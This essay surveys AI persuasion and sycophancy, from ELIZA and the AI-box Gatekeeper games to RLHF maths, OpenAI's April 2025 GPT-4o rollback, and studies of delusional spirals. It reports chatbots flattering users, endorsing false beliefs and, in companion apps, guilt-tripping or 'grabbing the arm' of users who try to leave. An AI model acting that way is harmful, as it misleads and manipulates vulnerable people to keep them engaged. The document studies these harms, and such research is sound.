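Weizenbaum at first expected people to stop being fooled by a program once it was explained to them. Shrager quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum credits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, with observing that behaviour looks intelligent only until the observer understands it. Weizenbaum then sarcastically proposed measuring the success of an "intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of people fooled by the time they took to catch on. In the 1966 paper he wrote that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks he could have written it himself.

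His secretary's behaviour doesn't quite refute this. She knew that ELIZA was a machine, and her request for privacy doesn't suggest that she forgot. Knowledge may correct what a person believes about a program without changing how it feels to talk to it. Weizenbaum noted in 1976 that many programmers, who know better than most people how computers work, form strong emotional ties to their own.

Language models also make the explanation less useful. Anyone with ELIZA's script can trace a reply back to the rule that produced it, as in the exchange about depression. An engineer can explain in general how a language model predicts words, but can't work through the calculation by hand to show why it produced a particular sentence, so the observer can never say that he could have written the program himself.

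Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was sentient, though he had more technical knowledge than almost any of its potential users. He acted on this belief, asking some 200 colleagues to take good care of LaMDA in his absence and inviting a lawyer to his home to talk to it. He said LaMDA had asked for one. Google rejected the claim of sentience, suspended him and later dismissed him, saying he had broken its data security rules.

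Lemoine's case goes well beyond anything Weizenbaum reported, because he took risks for what he saw as the program's benefit. But it is weak evidence that LaMDA was pursuing an aim. A model that has learned from human writing can easily produce a request for legal help in a conversation about its own rights, whether or not it has that aim. Lemoine made the plan, did the work, and decided that the request was sincere.

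In January 2023 a man with several years' experience in AI development and safety posted an account of a few days he had spent talking to a chatbot character. He looked down on language models at first, but by the end he had fallen in love with the character, wanted to improve its abilities and was debating with it whether its confinement was ethical. He felt that the program had hacked his mind, and wrote that if it had been a real artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's, he might have been unable to stop himself from letting it out.

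This man resembles Yudkowsky's Gatekeeper more closely than most chatbot users do, because he already regarded advanced AI as a grave danger. But he had not resolved to refuse anything, and he had no power to release the character, so his remark about letting it out is only a guess about what he would do. The Gatekeepers predicted their own behaviour badly, so his guess may also be wrong, in either direction. He felt manipulated, but that doesn't establish that the program was manipulating him in pursuit of a goal.

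One reader of the account thought people could defend themselves better if they noticed their emotional reactions as they happened. He doubted that ordinary people could do this reliably, because a strong enough emotion seems to override such awareness. His suggestion at least addresses the right problem, since the man in the account already knew how language models worked. But that man and Lemoine both became known because their expertise had failed to protect them, so we can't tell from these two cases whether expertise lowers the risk.

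### Østergaard's prediction

Weizenbaum wrote about normal people and short conversations. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard made a narrower prediction in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He argued, according to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), that chatbots could trigger psychosis in people already predisposed to it. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to someone alive, but the user knows it is a machine. Østergaard thought this tension could feed delusions, particularly when the chatbot also confirmed far-fetched ideas.

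In this argument, knowing that the chatbot is a machine gives little protection, because the tension comes from knowing this and still sensing a mind. A user who mistook the program for a person would have nothing to explain. Someone who feels the tension has to account for it, and a person prone to psychosis may arrive at a disturbing explanation. Østergaard's invented examples included a person who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, and another who believes that he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet.

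In the second example, the user can know that ChatGPT is a program and still trust its verdict that his plan is brilliant. This is closer to Weizenbaum's 1966 worry about credibility than to the secretary's wish for privacy. The ELIZA effect may make such praise more welcome, but the praise comes from the program, and ELIZA could not give any.

Østergaard had no verified cases in 2023. In August 2025, he reported receiving emails from users, relatives and journalists that described very long sessions in which odd ideas had hardened into convictions. Monthly views of his original article had risen from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June of that year, as news coverage increased. The views measure public attention, and people who write to a psychiatrist after reading about his prediction are not a random sample. But the emails do describe what he had already predicted in print.

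He didn't regard this as proof, and asked for verified case reports, interviews with the people affected and controlled experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with its users. The experiments would change only the program's behaviour while keeping users' tendency to see a mind in it roughly constant, as Weizenbaum had proposed to do with ELIZA.

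## Where the pressure comes from: an AI's own aim or training on approval

In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's predictions, the AI persuades people in order to achieve its own aim. From 2020 on, other writers expected ordinary chatbots to gain influence because companies would tune them to please users or keep users coming back. On this view, a chatbot can put steady pressure on people without having an aim of its own.

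### Forecasts about ordinary chatbots

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, asked whether AI could take over without general intelligence or any agency of its own. He labelled the essay speculation. The tools he found easy to imagine included "chatbots with millions of daily users continually optimized to maximize user engagement". Someone could then retrain these chatbots to persuade users that a certain government was good or a conspiracy theory was false. The aim belongs first to a company that wants people to keep chatting, and then to whoever has a message to spread.

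Kokotajlo thought persuasion could improve a lot, because a program can learn from millions of conversations what works on a given kind of person, and no human persuader has that much data. But he did not think AI-powered propaganda was likely to drive the world insane. He expected slow progress, better defences and a modest decline in how well society reasons. He gave only a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than the traditional problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

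Beth Barnes's 2021 essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, the Gatekeeper who had released the AI in Yudkowsky's third game. Barnes warned that even if nobody set out to build a persuasive system, companies might train on "naive customer feedback signals". Doing so would tend to produce systems that "tell people what they want to hear" and reinforce their existing beliefs. She advised developers not to fine-tune models on such feedback.

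Barnes doubted that a stranger could easily manipulate people in a short conversation, since evolution should have made them wary. She thought time was the scarcer resource. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and an AI could spend as many hours with each person as a partner does. She described three systems and estimated the chance that each would become technically possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans:

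| System | What it would have to do | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Within months, form an emotional bond with half of the people who try it, and sway their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Get half of its users to rely on it more than on their friends for answers they can't check, and to let it filter their news | 30% |
| Highly competent persuader | Win the trust of half of the people it talks to, over all other sources, after a warning that it may be lying | 15% |

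She called these numbers "very made-up". They are about what would be possible, and a company might never build such a system. The companion also had to convey whatever opinions its maker chose. A chatbot that only agrees with its user doesn't meet this condition, however attached the user becomes, because its opinions come from the user.

A commenter on the essay thought chatbots might plead for their own survival without any company planning it. Once people discussed whether chatbots fear being shut down, chatbots would sometimes repeat the idea, and users might reward the more moving answers. The commenter asked the language model GPT-3 five times about a law of this kind. Two answers supported the law, two opposed it and one was confused, so at that point the model showed no consistent preference that users' reactions could strengthen.

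Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a much shorter forecast on 25 October 2023. He expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before general intelligence, and added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". He gave no date and didn't say whose purposes the persuasion would serve.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) claims that 2025 proved Altman right, and cites suicides and delusions among chatbot users. But it attributes these cases to the chatbots' constant availability, personal tone and near-automatic agreement, and concludes that an AI's social presence is enough to make it dangerous. A chatbot could influence people in this way without superhuman skill at persuasion. Testing Altman's forecast requires comparing AI with the best human persuaders and checking whether it overtook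 them before it reached general intelligence. The forecast also mentions a "strange outcome", but almost any surprising event would count as one.

### How preference training works

Barnes's warning about customer feedback depends on how developers use people's judgements to shape a chatbot's behaviour. A newly built language model continues whatever text it receives, so developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use preference training, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or a second model that predicts people's ratings, rate more highly. The most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

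The language model writes two answers to the same message, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts which one people will pick. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, the usual formula is:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

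If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one scores a point higher, it should win about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would not change these chances.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score were all that counted, the model might drift into odd text that happened to score well. The developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number called beta sets its size. If training succeeds completely, the result is:

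trained policy(y) ∝ starting policy(y) × exp(r(y) / beta)

A policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers y. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must still be scaled to add up to one. When beta is small, the penalty is weak, so small differences in score have large effects.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and the model has only two possible answers, one that agrees and one that corrects him. At first it gives each answer half the time. Raters prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons, so the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. With beta at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The model now agrees about 88% of the time, although the raters were almost evenly split.

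The result depends heavily on beta. With beta at 1, the trained model would agree 55% of the time, as often as the raters preferred agreement, and at 0.05 it would agree 98% of the time. The starting model also matters, because one that already gives the right answer with confidence is much harder to push into agreement. If the starting model had agreed 1% of the time, the same training with beta at 0.1 would raise that to about 7%.

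This calculation assumes that every agreeing answer earns the same score and every correction earns the same lower score. It also assumes that the comparison formula describes the raters exactly, that the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly, that training reaches its optimum and that no other reward offsets this one. Real training departs from all of these, and a beta of 0.1 is only an example.

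### Does approval always favour agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on approval makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. When the push from training is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. (Their beta is the inverse of the one used here, so 0.1 here is 10 in their notation.)

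Training may not increase agreement even if raters favour it in most comparisons. For example, raters might choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where agreement would be absurd. Under the comparison formula, the strong dislike in the tenth pair outweighs the mild liking in the other nine, so weak training would reduce agreement. Strong training can still increase it, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores may come to dominate.

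Shapira and colleagues then measured the rewards directly. They took factual questions and added a mistaken opinion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

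The researchers also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score. On the roughly one-third of prompts where the rewards favoured agreement, having more answers to choose from made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic, while on the other prompts it made sycophancy less likely. A model that had gone through full preference training was also more sycophantic overall than its starting version. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct, so its answers may differ from those users normally see, and companies' own reward models may behave differently from public ones.

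A rater may prefer an answer that endorses a mistake because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the mistake. Shapira's team suspects, but did not test, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, since people tend to like hearing their false beliefs confirmed. If the team is right, feedback from ordinary users is riskier than feedback from hired raters who judge other people's conversations.

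They also propose correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.20 would exactly cancel the raters' bias, and the model would continue to agree half the time. In practice, developers would need a program that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult when the user only hints at a belief.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

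OpenAI ran into the problem with user feedback in the spring of 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and GPT-4o was the default model. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains each update on ideal responses, then on a mixture of reward signals that reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

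The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings come from the same people who wrote the messages, an arrangement that Shapira's team later suspected of producing the most bias.

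Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which describes how the company chose a version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers built many candidates and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. The engineers then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH internally and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

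The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to questions about subjects such as suicide, but it had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy. A chatbot that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them could therefore pass. Sycophancy could even improve the A/B test results, since those tests measured what users liked and how much they used the chatbot.

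Expert testers at OpenAI reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. According to both accounts, the company overrode the testers' unease because the results from users were good.

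OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduces the wording from before and after. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "sycophantic flattery". Training may therefore not have been the only cause, since the company had also explicitly asked for a milder form of the behaviour.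 On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gave its first explanation that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitting it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The employees interviewed by the New York Times also said that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI is well placed to know this, but it published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to consider blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

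HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't explain crises that began earlier or lasted for months. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and Altman described the last couple of updates as too "sycophant-y". OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

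OpenAI had plenty of warning. In 2020 its staff argued about Replika, a companion app built on its technology, because some users depended on it to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

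### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The company had collected examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily, and used them to train GPT-5 not to. In its own tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI wrote the test prompts to provoke sycophancy, so these percentages don't measure how often the models flattered people in ordinary use.

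OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Protests had saved GPT-4o once, but OpenAI later announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still using GPT-4o every day, so the demand that had helped HH win its A/B tests persisted.

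More recent figures are low, but they also come from the companies. Anthropic has an automated auditor score its models from 1 to 10 for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, averaged 1.60 over roughly 4,000 investigations, against 1.77 for Opus 5. An average this low is reassuring about typical behaviour, but it could hide a few very bad conversations. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's percentages, because the two companies measured different things.

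The crisis cases involve long conversations, which tests of single replies don't cover. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Researchers have begun to build tests for longer interactions. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy when a user keeps up the pressure over many turns, and *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines whether sycophancy persists in personal assistants with memory.

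Some writers doubt that changing the rewards addresses the real problem. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written in August 2025, points out that ChatGPT can explain why nobody should flatter a person on the edge of psychosis, but flatters such people anyway. This had continued for months while OpenAI tried to stop it. The paper takes this as evidence that training has given the system strange drives of its own that nobody intended. It grants that ChatGPT doesn't appear to plan. For instance, when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it doesn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

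But preference training would produce the same gap between words and behaviour. A model can learn from its training text that flattery is harmful and still flatter because training rewarded it. If sycophancy comes from those rewards, it should weaken when developers change what they reward, and the GPT-5 results suggest that it does. These results don't refute the supplement, which predicted that companies would suppress the visible symptoms but that the underlying drives would show up elsewhere. We would prefer the supplement's explanation only if the same drive reappeared in a new form after developers had stopped rewarding the old one.

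### When the user says goodbye

Some chatbots also resist what the user wants. Barnes noted in 2021 that Replika made its users feel guilty to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested whether six popular companion apps manipulate users who try to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read each reply and judged whether it was manipulative.

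In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a user's goodbye tried to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or described the companion grabbing the user's arm.

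The researchers then tested whether such replies work on people. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell. The companion answered with a plain goodbye or with one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then stop or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average further messages |
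|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A claim that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, but the starting point was close to zero, and the most effective reply kept people for little more than a minute and a half. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment or guilt. Among 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Some reassured the companion as they might a person.

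Most of these companies earn money when people stay, through advertisements, subscriptions or purchases, and the researchers see the replies as a way of exploiting the farewell. But their audit recorded only what the apps wrote, so it doesn't show what caused the replies. A company could have asked for companions that pressure users to stay, or training on engagement could have produced them. Some of the behavior may also have come from users, who create Character.ai's characters and may have drawn on the possessive lovers common in fiction. In a final experiment, participants said that the manipulative replies made them more likely to abandon the app, so replies that prolong a conversation may still drive users away. Training that rewards only the length of the current conversation would not take that loss into account.

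## The means: repeated agreement

The manipulative farewells in companion apps kept people talking for an extra minute or so. Agreement is a gentler pressure, and how it persuades is less obvious. A chatbot that tells a man he is right can change his mind if he counts its agreement as evidence, even though it gives him no new facts.

An invented example shows how far this mistake could take him. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that he has found an error in a famous mathematical proof. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, gives his new odds after the chatbot endorses the idea:

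new odds = old odds × P(endorsement if he is right) / P(endorsement if he is wrong)

His old odds are 1 to 9. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a correct idea as a mistaken one, so each endorsement doubles the odds. After ten endorsements the odds are 1,024 to 9, and he is about 99% sure. But preference training may have left the chatbot equally likely to endorse the idea whether or not it is correct. If so, the fraction is 1, the endorsements carry no information, and he should still be at 10%.

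He is also wrong to count the endorsements separately. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who hasn't heard the first, but the chatbot's earlier verdicts are part of the input for each new one. Even if the chatbot had good judgement, ten endorsements in one conversation might be worth little more than one.

### How user and chatbot reinforce each other

In a real conversation, unlike in the example, the chatbot's replies change along with the user's confidence. The result can be a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's statements of a false belief. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a user who suggests that he has found a secret pattern in stock market data. After the chatbot affirms the hunch, he grows more confident and returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms.

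Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, give the fullest account of why this might happen. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They use words like "belief" for the chatbot only as shorthand and don't claim that it believes anything.

A language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, producing text that fits what came before. If a user has spent fifty messages describing a plot against him, a reply that treats the plot as real may fit better than one that questions it. This adaptation needs no further training, and memory features can carry the effect into new conversations. The user tends to favour evidence for what he already thinks. He reads the reply as the view of an informed outsider who knows him well, although much of it comes from his own earlier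 messages.

Dohnány and colleagues think this could affect anyone, but that people with mental illness are at greater risk. People with psychosis often form confident beliefs on very little evidence. Isolated people have fewer friends who might question an odd idea, and they may talk to chatbots more. Two members of the team work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients who used chatbots heavily while developing psychosis or mania.

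The team tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Each conversation ran for ten messages and began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. The researchers paired five user profiles, which varied in how paranoid they were about the workplace, with six styles of chatbot reply. Another copy of the model then rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid answer from the other, even after accounting for how paranoid the answering side had already been. The user influenced the chatbot more (a coefficient of 0.52) than the chatbot influenced the user (0.37).

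This is a demonstration more than a test. The researchers instructed the programs to show paranoia and to reply in particular styles, and the same model played both the user and the chatbot and scored the results. No human users took part, so it did not show a person becoming more suspicious. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common the effect is.

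### Would a rational user be safe?

The account so far relies on human bias, so it might seem that a careful reasoner has nothing to fear. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this with a mathematical model of a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

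1. She states an opinion, which the model draws at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, as a report of a rare allergic reaction might.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if neither fact will do.
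4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

The researchers tried eleven values from 0 to 1 for π, the chance that any given reply is sycophantic, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value. They counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Each reported fact multiplies or divides the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so she passes 99% once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it.

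With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became certain of the falsehood. They did so significantly more often when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was, half of them did. The other half became certain of the truth, for equally bad reasons. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level, so in the model agreement does harm beyond that of false information.

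Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They made the chatbot report only true facts, and they made the user suspicious. The suspicious user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She estimates that frequency, π, from the conversation as it proceeds.

| Chatbot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Trusting | Rise steadily with π, to 50% |
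| Reports only true facts | Trusting | Fewer, but still rise with π |
| May invent facts | Suspicious | Far fewer; above the impartial level when π is 0.1 to 0.5, then decline |
| Reports only true facts | Suspicious | Few, but above the impartial level from π = 0.2 upwards |

Limiting the chatbot to true facts doesn't fully protect the trusting user, because it can still choose which ones to share. Both of the chatbot's facts support the truth in 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, a sycophantic chatbot can back the falsehood with a true fact when she states it, whereas an impartial chatbot would share such a fact in only 40% of all rounds. Once she states the falsehood in nearly every round, most of the true facts she hears from an always sycophantic chatbot support it.

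The suspicious user has to judge both the chatbot's honesty and her own belief from the same replies. Repeated agreement may mean that the chatbot is flattering her, or that it is honest and she is right. If it agreed with everything, she would soon notice and stop learning from it. A chatbot that flatters her some of the time is more dangerous, because she is right to give its replies some weight but can't tell which ones deserve it. Flattery is also harder to detect when the chatbot selects truths than when it makes things up, and for this user the truthful chatbot caused more spirals.

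Suspicion also seems to have failed to protect some real users. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men in the news who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but spiralled further anyway. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others didn't mind it.

The model probably overstates some dangers, because its user has no source of information except the chatbot and can't ask a doctor or a friend. Chandra and colleagues see her as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but this holds only for people who take the chatbot's replies as evidence. Someone who ignored the chatbot altogether would not be misled by it, even though they would reason less well than she does.

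The results also depend on her initial belief. If she began with only a 10% belief in the falsehood and every reply was sycophantic, she would have less than one chance in a thousand of becoming certain of it under the model's rules. She would mention the falsehood in about one round in ten, and in the others the chatbot would agree with her doubts. The man with the mathematical proof went from 10% to 99% because he brought up the same hunch every time. Agreement is therefore most dangerous to someone who keeps returning to one idea, as people with a new obsession do.

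It is also unclear how sycophantic real chatbots are in the model's sense. Chandra and colleagues put π at roughly 50–70%, based on an earlier test of several models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that this test, which used medical and mathematical questions, found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but that the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. Still, even a small effect would matter with so many users. Chandra's team quotes Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

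### What agreement does to people in experiments

Batista and Griffiths also used a rational user in their analysis, and then tested its prediction on people. Suppose a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's guess, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world. If d₀ is what she knew before, d₁ is the chatbot's example and h is any possible explanation, then on average:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

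Each such user grows surer of her own guess, but the average belief in each explanation across many users stays the same, because right and wrong guesses receive equally good support. This kind of agreement is therefore a poor tool for getting everyone to believe the same thing.

The researchers recruited 557 people online for a number game. Each saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all the numbers were even. People often guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. They can't discover their mistake from 8-10-12, which fits both rules, but they can from 2-8-14. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that chose sequences in different ways.

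| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

People using the default chatbot did no better than those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm whatever they guessed. People who received random sequences found the rule five times as often and also lost most of their confidence, because the sequences kept contradicting their guesses. In a fifth group, whose chatbot praised them warmly but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule.

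The default chatbot had a small effect on confidence, and participants had little reason to care about the answer. The payment was $1.10, and half of them finished within 5.4 minutes. Batista and Griffiths can't say why the chatbot chose confirming examples. Preference training may have taught it to, or it may have treated a guess as a request for more examples of the same kind.

Other experiments covered topics closer to people's own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two preregistered experiments on conflicts between people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for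 eight rounds.

Participants whose chatbot took their side in the live conversation rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The two groups called their chatbots fair and objective equally often.

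However, the researchers had told the comparison chatbot to treat the person's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the results show the difference between a chatbot that sides with people and one that condemns them. Part of that difference may come from the condemnation. The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts, to avoid distressing anyone, and measured what people intended to do without checking whether they later apologised.

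Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, adding an experiment with 801 people for a total of 2,405. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This did not significantly change how much a flattering reply influenced them, nor did a warm, human style in the earlier experiment. The ELIZA effect may draw people into long conversations, but these results suggest that agreement can influence people without it.

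The third set of experiments concerns politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants first stated their view on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a condition (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). According to Batista and Griffiths, a short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain. It also raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. PsyPost reported in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

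Together these experiments are strong evidence that agreement can raise people's confidence within minutes, including people with no known vulnerability. They did not make anyone delusional, and no ethics committee would allow a study that tried to. The effect of the hundredth endorsement is unknown. The man with the proof doubled his odds with each endorsement, but a real user might discount praise as he got used to it, or become more dependent on it.

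### Conversations from people who were harmed

Several teams have tested chatbots in long conversations about delusions, using one language model to write the user's messages and another to judge whether the chatbot's replies encourage the delusion. These tests can compare chatbots safely, but the simulated user's model and instructions determine how its beliefs change.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 real users who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. Many came through a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 features, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to label every message for them. On a sample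 of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority label from human annotators 78% of the time.

The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or his ideas in 37.5% of their messages. They often restated what he had said, extended it, and told him it was unusual and had large implications. One told a user that his latest insight was the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. This goes beyond agreement because the chatbot adds claims the user hadn't made, which he can take up in his next message.

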